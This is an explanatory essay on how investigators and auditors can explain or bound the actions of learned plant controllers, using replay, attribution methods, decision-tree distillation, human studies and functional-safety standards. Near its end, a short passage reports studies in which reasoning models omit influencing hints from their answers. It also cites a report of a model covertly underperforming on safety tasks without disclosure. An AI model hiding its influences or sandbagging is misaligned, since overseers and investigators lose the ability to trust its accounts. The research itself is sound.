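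A learned controller on this column sets the steam and reflux flows once a minute. At 03:10 it raises the steam setpoint from 10.0 to 11.2 tonnes per hour and the reflux from 40 to 46. At 03:17 the pressure reaches 6 bar and a relief valve lifts. Investigators want to know why the controller added heat when the pressure was already climbing.

Investigators would probably begin with the physically possible causes. BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* on the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery lists several ways a column could have become overpressured, including too much heat, water turning to steam, leftover nitrogen and the wrong feed. It also includes a finding that an operator overfilled and overheated the column without understanding that this would help raise the pressure. In the hypothetical case, investigators have no operator to question about the steam, so they have to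 work from records.

The plant's historian, the database that records its operating data, should show when the setpoints changed, whether the flows followed them and how the pressure responded. But many historians save space by storing a reading only when it has changed by more than a set amount, so the record may omit small pressure changes that the controller received. The controller may also run on a separate server, and if that server's clock is 90 seconds off, investigators may not be able to tell whether the pressure started climbing before or after the controller added steam.

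**Replay.** Investigators can run the stored controller again on its recorded inputs and see whether it repeats its action. An action at time t depends on four things:

aₜ = π_θ(sₜ, hₜ, εₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the observed state, h for anything the controller remembers from earlier steps and ε for any random numbers it draws. If replay reproduces the 03:10 action and the few hundred actions before it, investigators can be fairly sure that they have the right version and inputs. Matching a single action is weaker evidence, since two versions might produce the same action at that moment. If replay gives a steam setpoint of 10.3 instead of 11.2, something is wrong or missing, but investigators can't tell what from the mismatch alone.

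Weights are easy to lose because a site may keep only the current file and overwrite it with each update. Investigators could train a substitute on the logged inputs and actions, but it would imitate the original less accurately in the unusual minutes under investigation than in ordinary operation. Retraining can also mislead investigators if the new training data include the incident. The updated controller may have learned not to add steam in that state, so replaying the incident with that version would hide the original controller's error.

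If a vendor hosts the model on its own servers, the site may have little more than the setpoints it received. Investigators would then need the vendor to supply the weights and inputs, and perhaps to run the replay itself, much as the NTSB relied on Uber. The vendor might also have updated the model without telling the site.

The historian may not store every input the controller used. If the product price is missing, investigators can probably look it up. Values that the controller's own software calculated are harder to recover, for example when it averaged a noisy reading or replaced a bad signal with the last good one. The historian would then hold the original reading rather than the value the controller acted on.

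The replay also has to reproduce the controller's memory, because a controller that starts at 03:10 with an empty memory may act differently. Investigators can start the replay earlier and let the memory fill up. If each one-minute step keeps 90% of the previous contents, the effect of a wrong starting point falls to 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, of its original size after an hour. But a network can learn to hold a value indefinitely, such as a sign that the column has been unstable since the last restart. In that case the replay has to begin at the restart, and investigators need every input since then.

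Some controllers also choose their actions partly at random. Engineers usually turn this randomness off after training, but it often stays on in LLM agents. Suppose replay produces an average steam setpoint of 10.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which puts the recorded 11.2 two standard deviations above the average. If the draws are normally distributed, one at least this high comes up about 2.3% of the time, or 33 times a day for a controller that acts every minute. Investigators can look for what raised the average to 10.8, but the other 0.4 was chance. If the site had stored the random seed, the number from which the program generates its draws, they could repeat the exact action but still wouldn't find a reason for the 0.4.

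**Altered inputs.** Now suppose the site kept everything and the replay matches. A spare thermometer shows that the bottom of the column was 2 °C hotter than the controller's reading. Investigators rerun the 03:10 step, changing one input at a time:

| Inputs | Steam setpoint (tonnes per hour) |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 11.2 |
| Bottom temperature corrected by 2 °C | 10.1 |
| Product price from the previous day | 10.4 |
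| Column pressure 0.5 bar higher | 11.1 |

With the correct temperature, the controller would have set the setpoint 1.1 lower and added hardly any steam. Using the previous day's price instead would have lowered the setpoint by 0.8, so it would have added much less steam. Investigators can therefore say that both the thermometer and the price mattered, but they can't simply divide the increase between them, because the two reductions add up to more than the whole increase of 1.2.

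The last row is the least reliable, though it looks the most alarming because the controller barely reacted to higher pressure. In a real column, higher pressure would come with different temperatures, so changing the pressure alone may give the controller a combination of inputs that was absent from its training data. Correcting the thermometer doesn't have this problem, since it brings the inputs closer to the column's true state.

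Each of these tests also covers only one step. If the controller had set the steam to 10.1, the column would have been in a different state at 03:11, and the recorded inputs would no longer apply. Investigators need a simulation of the column to find out whether the relief valve would have stayed shut. Simulations are often least trustworthy near the relief pressure, because plants rarely operate there, so there is little data to check the simulation against. Uber's test had a similar limit, because once the simulated car brakes, the recorded sensor data no longer match its position.

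**Reward and training data.** Investigators still want to know why training produced a controller that reacts so little to pressure. Perhaps the reward subtracts a penalty only above 5.5 bar, so the controller had little to gain from backing off earlier. Or perhaps the training simulator never included a partly blocked condenser, which this column turned out to have, so extra steam in the simulator would have improved purity without the pressure rising out of control. Both explanations fit the evidence, but the first calls for a different reward and the second for different training.

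One way to find out is to train new controllers. Training involves chance, so investigators would need to train several with the original settings, several with an earlier pressure penalty and several with blocked condensers in the simulator. If only those with the earlier penalty back off, the reward becomes the more likely explanation. This test requires the original simulator and settings, which may belong to the vendor. Its results are also evidence about the training method in general, and the controller in the incident may have had a flaw that the new ones don't share.

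An operator who had made the same change might have explained in a minute that the bottom temperature looked low, the price was good and nobody was watching the pressure. Investigators would have to check this, but they would know where to start. With the learned controller, they have to think of checking the thermometer, the price and the pressure on their own, although explanation algorithms might help them choose what to check. An LLM agent could supply a written account, but it might be as unreliable as the accounts at Daejeon.

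In one respect, a well-recorded controller is easier to investigate than a person. With the right version, inputs, memory and random seed, investigators can rerun its decision a thousand times, changing one temperature each time, and no run carries any memory of the accident. They could not do this with the Mitsui operator.

### Why an audit is a different task

An auditor who visited the column a month earlier would have had to judge how the controller would behave in conditions it might not have met yet.

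A clean record is weak evidence for this. According to Bureaucracy Times, Shell had isolated furnaces and returned them to service 19 times before the explosion. If each attempt carried the same independent risk, 19 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 15%. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. The Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two, neither of which involved a pedestrian.

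In both cases, an auditor could have learned more from how the system was set up. Shell's hazard analysis had identified backflow as potentially fatal. Bureaucracy Times reports that the analysis relied on an alarm that was out of service on the day of the accident and a start-up procedure that nobody was using. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The auditor can also test a learned controller in simulation. For the hypothetical column, the tests might include blocked condensers, faulty thermometers and sudden price changes. If the controller passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in less than about 0.1% of such cases. This conclusion applies only to that version of the controller and to upsets like those tested, and only as far as the simulation is accurate. An explanation would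 help the auditor choose better tests. If it showed that the controller largely ignores pressure below 5.5 bar, for example, the auditor would know to try a slow rise towards that level.

Auditors and investigators therefore face different problems. If a site has overwritten last year's weights, an investigator may be unable to explain last year's accident, but an auditor can still test the current version. An update the day after the test is a bigger problem for the auditor, because the results may no longer apply. Replay is useful to both. An auditor can pick ten ordinary actions from the past year and ask the site to reproduce them, which would expose lost versions and missing inputs before an investigator needs them.

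## Can explanation methods show why a controller acted?

Replay lets an investigator change a controller's inputs one at a time, but the investigator has to choose which inputs to change. That is easy with seven inputs and hard with two hours of readings from a whole refinery unit. Explanation methods could narrow the search. Most are post hoc, meaning that a separate program examines the controller after the action without changing it. That program can be wrong about the controller, so investigators also need to test whether its explanation is faithful to how the controller works.

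### Dividing an action among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the action. Suppose a hypothetical controller sets the load on an air compressor from two inputs, the tank pressure and a forecast of demand. It normally runs the compressor at 50%. One morning the pressure is low, the forecast is high, and the controller chooses 80%. An engineer runs it on all four combinations:

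| Pressure | Forecast | Compressor load |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 50% |
| As recorded | Usual | 60% |
| Usual | As recorded | 55% |
| As recorded | As recorded | 80% |

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the usual way to divide the extra 30 points. For input i it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and n is the number of inputs. The term v(S) is the controller's output when the inputs in S have their recorded values and the rest have their usual ones. In effect, the engineer switches the inputs from usual to recorded values in every possible order and averages how much each one adds to the output. Pressure adds 10 points if it is switched first (60 − 50) and 25 if it is switched second (80 − 55), so its share is 17.5. The forecast adds 5 or 20, so its share is 12.5.

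The split between the two shares is partly a convention, even though they add up to exactly 30. Fifteen of those points appear only when the pressure is low and the forecast is high together, and the formula simply gives half of them to each. The shares also depend on what counts as usual. If the engineer takes as the reference a busy shift, with the forecast always as high as it was that morning, the starting load is 55% and pressure gets all 25 points of the increase, although the controller and its action are the same. After an accident, the firm that supplied the forecasts and the firm that maintained the pressure sensor would have reason to prefer different references.

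Calculating Shapley values exactly for n inputs requires 2ⁿ combinations, which is 128 for seven inputs and about 10¹⁵ for fifty, so software estimates them from samples. The best-known version is SHAP. Bezold and colleagues applied it to their compressor policy, using 1,024 randomly generated states as the reference. With a single compressor, pressure had an average SHAP value of 0.374 on a scale where 1 is full load. With three compressors, they calculated SHAP values for the sum of the outputs. That sum stays the same if the policy moves load from one machine to another, so these values can't show why the policy moved the load.

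Saliency is a simpler form of attribution. It measures how much the action would change if one input changed very slightly:

gⱼ = |∂π(s)/∂sⱼ|

Gradient-based explanation methods measure how much a controller's output would change if an input changed slightly. An engineer can use them to find out what the controller is sensitive to at that moment, which may differ from what caused the action. For example, if a controller runs a compressor at full load because pressure is low, a slightly different pressure would still give full load, so the gradient is zero even though pressure is the whole reason for the action.

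Bezold and colleagues compared SHAP and saliency and found that both usually ranked pressure first and the nearest forecast second. The measures disagreed in one setup with three compressors, where SHAP ranked the load on one compressor above the nearest forecast and saliency ranked it below. The researchers take the broad agreement as robust evidence about the policy. It is some evidence, but they calculated both measures from the same network on randomly generated states and had no known right answer to check either against.

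### Testing whether an explanation depends on the controller

Researchers can test an explanation method without knowing the correct explanation by damaging the network on purpose. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using image classifiers. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to such a network. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculated the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal. Maps made from plain gradients did, but those from a popular variant called Guided Backprop hardly changed even when every weight was random. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, and Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Its maps looked much like the output of an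 edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images used. Guided Backprop passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing the test on one set of images therefore doesn't rule out a method for every use. The test still takes little work, and an investigator could run it on the controller in question by scrambling a copy of the weights and checking whether the explanation changes.

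Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the network in some way. People usually go further and make claims about what the network is doing. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain RL agents that play Atari games. It found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims were backed by any further experiment. The paper then tested some claims of its own.

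In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, saliency maps highlight the area around a gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for the gap. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. If the agent were aiming for the gap, the highlight should have moved with it and stayed about as strong, but it faded when the gap moved left and grew stronger when the gap moved right.

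In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random values. The agent played worse, by different amounts, so the displayed score did affect its play. But the highlighting of the score followed nearly the same pattern each time, so it did not show which changes would harm play. A third hypothesis, that the maps highlight enemies close to the player, also failed, because moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting.

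A plant controller's inputs are easier to interpret than pixels because they are named readings. But as with an image-based controller, showing that it is sensitive to pressure does not show that it was avoiding the pressure limit, and that claim needs the same kind of test.

### Changing the situation

A counterfactual explanation describes a different situation in which the controller would have acted differently. The usual procedure is to pick another action a′ and search for the nearest state that produces it:

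minimise d(s, s′), subject to π(s′) = a′

Here d measures how far the altered state s′ is from the recorded state s. For the hypothetical compressor, the answer might be that the controller would have stayed below 70% if the forecast had been a fifth lower. Anyone who can run the controller can check this. A slightly higher pressure might have had the same effect. The choice of d determines which of these altered states is nearest to s, and there is no natural way to weigh a change of one bar against a change of one degree.

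The nearest state may also be physically impossible. Atrey and colleagues distinguish between altering the picture an agent receives and altering the game itself, which then draws a consistent picture. In a plant, the equivalent of altering the game is to change the demand in a simulator and let the pressure, flows and loads follow. Overwriting a single reading, which is like altering the picture, suits questions about a faulty sensor.

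Bezold and colleagues also tested their policy by altering its inputs. They held the pressure at each of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. The output rose smoothly with one compressor but in jumps with three, as the policy brought in more machines. An engineer can see from these curves where the thresholds are, which no attribution score shows.

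### Splitting the reward

Attribution and counterfactuals concern the inputs. Reward decomposition concerns what the controller expected to gain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the standard form. Before training, the designer splits the reward into parts with a plain meaning, and the controller learns a separate forecast for each:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

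Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the controller expects if it takes action a in state s, and c labels the parts. Take a compressor controller rewarded for low energy cost, no excess pressure and little switching, and suppose it has just turned a machine off. The numbers are again hypothetical:

| Part of the reward | Turn off | Keep running | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −9 | −12 | +3 |
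| Excess pressure | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Switching | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | −14 | −17 | +3 |

The controller turned the machine off because it predicted that the reduction in energy and pressure penalties would outweigh the switching penalty. This is close to the explanation an operator might give, and an investigator can compare it with what happened. If the pressure penalty for turning off turned out to be −20, the controller's forecast was wrong, and the investigator would next ask why.

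The method works this way only if the controller chooses by comparing these totals. Many policies, including the one Bezold and colleagues trained, output an action directly and use value forecasts only during training. For these policies, a decomposed forecast describes the action's likely results but played no part in the choice. A site also can't easily add the method after an accident, because the designer has to split the reward before training.

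Showing an agent's rewards as bars seems to help people understand the agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants who saw the bars understood an agent better than those who did not (p = 0.012), and saliency maps helped about as much. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that the bars helped people judge what agents preferred in both test environments, one of them a driving simulation.

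### Copying the controller into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the pressure below 7.5 bar?", that ends in an action. If a tree behaves like the network, an engineer can read the tree instead. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an early and still much-cited way to build such a tree.

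VIPER first lets the network control a simulation and records what it does in each state. It fits a tree to these examples and then lets the tree take control. The tree makes mistakes and drifts into states that the network would have avoided, so VIPER records what the network would have done there, adds those examples and fits a new tree. After several rounds it keeps the best tree. It also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly, measured by

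ℓ(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected reward when the network is in control, and the minimum is over all actions, so ℓ(s) is the expected reward lost by taking the worst action. A tree that copies the network in 99% of states can still be useless if the other 1% are the dangerous ones.

In two versions of Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart, decision trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes performed as well as the neural networks. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them. For their simplified Pong, an attempted proof revealed a starting position from which the tree would lose, which ordinary test play might have missed however long it ran. They removed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer.

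Even an exact decision tree can be too hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot follow the deep trees VIPER may grow. It also notes that VIPER handles only a fixed list of actions, so VIPER suits switching a compressor on or off better than setting a valve anywhere between 0 and 100%.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, tried something similar on a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller has 219 possible actions and relieves overloaded lines by changing which busbar (a shared conductor inside a substation) a line or generator connects to. They trained a neural network, recorded its choices when at least one line was above 85% of its limit, and fitted a decision tree with 100 end points to those choices.

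The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, but this agreement was easier to achieve because two of the 219 actions dominated the network's choices. The tree and the network differed more in which inputs they relied on. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one input at a time to see which mattered most. For the network it was the load on line 11, while for the tree it was which busbar a certain element was connected to. An investigator who used the tree to explain the network's behavior would often identify the action correctly but misunderstand why the network chose it.

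The tree was a better controller than the network, though. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for a baseline that did nothing.

### Should the controller be readable in the first place?

That result fits an argument in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons, as the grid tree often did. Engineers also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one when something goes wrong. Rudin concludes that designers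 should use models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin rejects as a myth the common objection that readable models perform worse, at least for data whose variables have clear meanings. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. But a failure predictor is easier to simplify than a controller, because even a small error by a controller changes the next state it has to deal with.

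Evidence from control tasks is mixed and mostly comes from small problems. The VIPER trees performed as well as the networks they copied, but Bastani and colleagues also report that an existing method for training trees without a network to copy failed even on the cart-and-pole task, and that networks outperformed another kind of readable policy on the same task. The grid tree outperformed its network, but this is weak evidence of how it would compare with a well-trained one, since Dmitruka and Freivalds describe theirs as only partly trained. They suggest that the tree did better because it always took its preferred action, while the network sometimes picked a worse one at random. In one scenario, the tree also briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

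For chemical processes, *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* reports that tuning a readable recipe takes much less data than ordinary RL and handles constraints better. But at the column at Yokkaichi, Yokogawa's learned policy succeeded after PID loops and model-based control had both failed. Nobody has published an attempt to run that column from a decision tree or a recipe, so it is unclear whether it needed an opaque policy or whether a better readable one would have worked.

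Even a small loss in performance can matter. The compressor policy saved about 4% of energy in total, so a readable version that saved three points less would hardly be worth installing. But a site that trains a policy already has a simulator, and could use it to train a readable controller and measure the difference. If the loss is half a percent, the case for the opaque controller is weak.

### Do people find faults better with explanations?

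In the best experiment with industrial workers, 48 employees at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*). All saw an AI's quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. The heatmap group averaged 96.3% accuracy (weighting good and faulty boards equally), compared with 88.6% for the others, and overruled 96.9% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 86.4%.

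In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but only because the radiologists accepted more of the AI's correct answers. They overruled fewer of its mistakes with heatmaps (50.8%) than without (57.7%), which suggests that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing too.

The difference may be how easily people can check what the heatmap shows. A worker can look at the marked spot and see that a component is missing. A faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge, and when a chart attributes 17.5 points of a compressor's load to pressure, an operator can't check that by looking.

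Fault diagnosis is closer to an investigator's work. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people diagnosed anomalies with an AI's help, once with explanations and once without. They performed better and trusted the AI more with explanations. Worryingly, their trust did not depend on whether they were given an accurate or an inaccurate AI. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), 45 untrained people watched simulated robots fail, and those who received an explanation were better at identifying the failure and its remedy.

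Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) report in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* that performance improved when people received instructions about one specific weakness of the AI supporting them. This kind of explanation describes the system in general, so a site could write it once and teach it to every operator.

Wrong explanations can do harm even when the AI's advice is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), 160 people worked with an AI that sometimes gave correct advice with an incorrect explanation. They picked up the faulty reasoning and did worse when they later worked without the AI. A plant operator could similarly learn a false rule from the explanations of a controller that had run the plant well.

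People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals, including dying quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had, a question that random guessing would get right 25% of the time.

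| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The reward forecast beat guessing only because of one goal, dying quickly, which was the only one with negative rewards. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. With the verbal descriptions, the more confident people were, the less often they were right. This affects how to read *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults*, in which ventilation engineers reported more confidence and satisfaction with adapted SHAP charts. Their confidence may have been justified, but a survey can't establish that.

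None of these experiments tested whether plant operators or accident investigators could say why a learned controller had acted. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a similar setting, a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. But it compared people who received AI suggestions with people who received none, so it can't isolate the effect of explaining the suggestions.

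A planned benchmark would come closer to testing whether explanation methods show why a controller acted. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose to break RL controllers on purpose. In one case, a data-centre cooling controller gets a temperature reading that is 5 °C too high. In another, a cooling controller trained on summer weather has to run in winter. An AI coding agent would then use one explanation method at a time to diagnose and repair the controller, and each method would be scored by how well the repaired controller works. In one group of runs, the agent would have no explanation method. This comparison is needed because, in an earlier test on language models that Rachum and colleagues cite, none of the explanation methods did better than using no method. The benchmark had no results as of August 2026.

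### When the controller writes its own explanation

An LLM agent can explain its reasons without a separate program, and its account reads like a witness statement. Researchers usually test such accounts by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it when it changes the answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

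Newer models can do much better, depending on where one looks. Reasoning models write out their thinking first and then a separate answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) counted how often each part acknowledged the hint, and these three models showed the widest gaps:

| Model | In the thinking | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

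If a site stores only the answer, which is what an operator would normally see, it may throw away nearly every mention of what influenced the action.

These percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on the method used to decide whether a passage acknowledges the hint. The study's two automatic methods gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, and their results differed most for hints that appeal to a user's opinion. Models also acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. In a control room, such pressure might come from an operator's note that the steam valve is probably to blame. An agent could follow the note and then give only technical reasons.

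An account can also leave out how well the agent did its work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it.

### What an investigator could put in a report

An explanation becomes evidence when it correctly predicts what the controller will do in an untested case. The most direct way to meet this standard is to change an input and run the controller again. For example, "With the forecast a fifth lower, the load would have stayed below 70%" is a causal claim about the controller that the other side's expert can check by repeating the run.

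Shapley values are also calculated from runs of this kind, so the table of outputs is better evidence than the shares derived from it. Anyone with the controller can check that it chooses 60% when only the pressure is low, but no check in the plant can show whether 17.5 points is the right share for pressure. An investigator who does report shares should also state the reference used to calculate them.

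Saliency maps and decision trees are useful for deciding what to test. A tree might contain a rule that the network switches a line whenever a certain busbar is in use. The investigator should first check that the tree and the network choose the same action in the state at the time of the incident, then change which busbar is in use in the simulator and see whether the network's action changes. If it doesn't, the rule doesn't explain why the network acted. If the tree was running the grid, the rule is the actual reason for the action and doesn't need this test.

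Investigators can also test an agent's written explanation, but they need many runs because the agent's output varies. Suppose an agent wrote that it had raised an airflow setpoint because the humidity was high. The investigator could run it 50 times on the recorded inputs and 50 times with only the humidity changed to normal. If the agent raises the setpoint 45 times in the first set and 6 times in the second, the humidity did drive the action. If it raises the setpoint 44 times in the second set, the stated reason is almost certainly wrong.

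These tests require someone to run the controller, but only some of the methods, such as gradients and the weight-scrambling test, require its weights. A vendor that refuses to hand over the weights could still run a list of altered inputs under an investigator's supervision and return the outputs.

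## Is an explanation needed if an independent safety system limits the controller?

Safety engineers already protect plants from their control systems without needing to know why those systems act as they do. A switch that shuts off the steam at 6 bar works the same way whether a stuck valve or a neural network has raised the pressure. On this view, a site can run an opaque controller within fixed limits if separate equipment enforces the limits and engineers have verified that equipment.

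### The case for certifying limits

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) uses the term "separation" for a design in which a gate checks each action the learned controller proposes, and passes, changes or rejects it. The safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe) then depends on the gate, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the argument. This matters because learned controllers change faster than anyone could recertify the whole loop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also aims to restrict the controller's authority, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) cites versions of the approach that assume no knowledge of a controller's internals.

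A limit enforced by an independent safety system applies to every action, including those nobody would have thought to ask about, while an explanation covers only one action in one state, and the next action may have a different reason. The limit also applies to operators, whose reasons no designer can know in advance.

### Integrity levels and failure on demand

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such protective equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the field's two main standards, IEC 61508 for industry in general and IEC 61511 for process plants. Engineers list the hazardous events at a site and estimate how often each would happen without protection. They then add safety functions, such as "close the steam valve above 6 bar", until the remaining risk is tolerable.

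Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL), which depends on the average probability that it fails when the process needs it. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. IEC (2003), in the first edition of IEC 61511, sets these bands:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
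| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

For simple equipment, the probability is roughly

PFD ≈ λT/2

where λ is the rate of dangerous faults that stay hidden until someone tests the equipment, and T is the time between tests. A valve that develops such a fault 0.01 times a year, with a test every year, has a PFD of 0.005 and falls in SIL 2. Testing it every six months halves the figure. No explanation method offers a comparable number for the money.

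Engineers trust the ordinary control system far less than they trust the safety system. Unless a site builds the control system to the safety standards, IEC allows it a risk reduction of less than 10. The consultancy Kenexis says in a podcast that the later edition keeps this limit and also restricts how many times a site may count the control system in one accident scenario. A site also may not assume that dangerous control-system failures are rarer than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one every 11 years. According to Kenexis, a site that claims a lower rate has in effect made the loop SIL 1 equipment. An AI controller with a perfect record therefore gets no more credit for reducing risk than a PID loop. The designer does not need the controller to explain its actions, because the design already assumes that it will sometimes act dangerously.

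### How a controller raises the risk without touching the SIS

The assumed failure rate still enters the calculation:

accidents per year = demands per year × PFD

With a PFD of 0.005, a controller that triggers the SIS 0.1 times a year gives 0.0005 accidents a year, or one every 2,000 years. If the controller triggers the same SIS once a year, the accident rate is ten times higher, at 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. To get back to 0.0005, the site would need a SIL 3 function or a controller that stays further from the limit.

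A controller can increase demands on the safety system without malfunctioning. If running close to the pressure limit saves steam, a policy may learn to run there, and ordinary disturbances will then push the process over the limit more often. A good policy could instead reduce demands and make the plant safer.

The multiplication holds only while demands are rare. When they are frequent, the first demand after a hidden fault leads to an accident, which reveals the fault, so equipment that fails 0.01 times a year cannot let through many more than 0.01 accidents a year. For functions that act more than about once a year, IEC 61508 therefore uses dangerous failures per hour instead. A rate of 0.01 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1. A controller can move the same valve from SIL 2 to SIL 1 by creating demands more often. The cap of 0.01 also assumes random faults, so it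 does not hold if the controller makes pressure rise too fast for the valve, because the valve will then act too late every time.

A site can detect a higher demand rate without any explanation of the controller's actions, and IEC requires procedures for comparing actual demand rates with the assumed ones. If the true rate has risen from 0.1 to 1 a year, the site has a 59% chance of seeing at least two trips within two years, compared with under 2% at the old rate. But two years is a long time for a controller that gets regular updates, and each update may change the rate again. The separation is incomplete because the safety case for the SIS includes a demand rate that depends on the controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* also warns that nobody had precisely stated the conditions for separation, and that one widely used certification pattern violates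 them.

### Where the standards put AI

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, which informs engineers but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted an identical text as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into four levels. At level A the AI works inside the safety system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop that system. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, such as an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. By that example, the steam-saving controller belongs at level C even if it shares no hardware with the SIS. Level D is for AI that has no effect on the safety function because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

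The difference matters most for technology that neither existing standards nor extra methods can make safe enough, which TR 5469 calls Class III. Deep networks often belong there or one class below. At level D, a site can apply the usual risk-reduction methods to any class of AI, even one that keeps learning during operation. At level C, the report knows of no adequate methods for Class III, and AI of the other classes must finish learning before use. So the argument from limits fits level D well, but a site that relies on it has to show that the controller leaves the demand rate alone. (Whether such a controller is also a "safety component" in EU law is a separate question.)

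ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor that sets requirements, was in preparation in 2026. Its first part covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect a system that uses AI, according to the German standards institute's page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

IEC 61508 is also under revision. IEC (2026) lists the vote on the third edition as closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition clarifies how AI fits its scope, but its AI requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis, and it refers to outside guidance for the rest. Sites will probably need TS 22440 for the detail.

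### A simple controller in reserve

An SIS usually shuts something down, which is expensive. Many designs therefore put a simpler controller between the AI and the SIS. *GURU* (2026) traces this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, to work by Sha in 2001. Engineers work out a set of states R from which the simple controller can always bring the process back without crossing a limit. A decision module then allows the AI's action a in state s only if

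f(s, a, d) ∈ R for every disturbance d the designers allow for

where f predicts the next state. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

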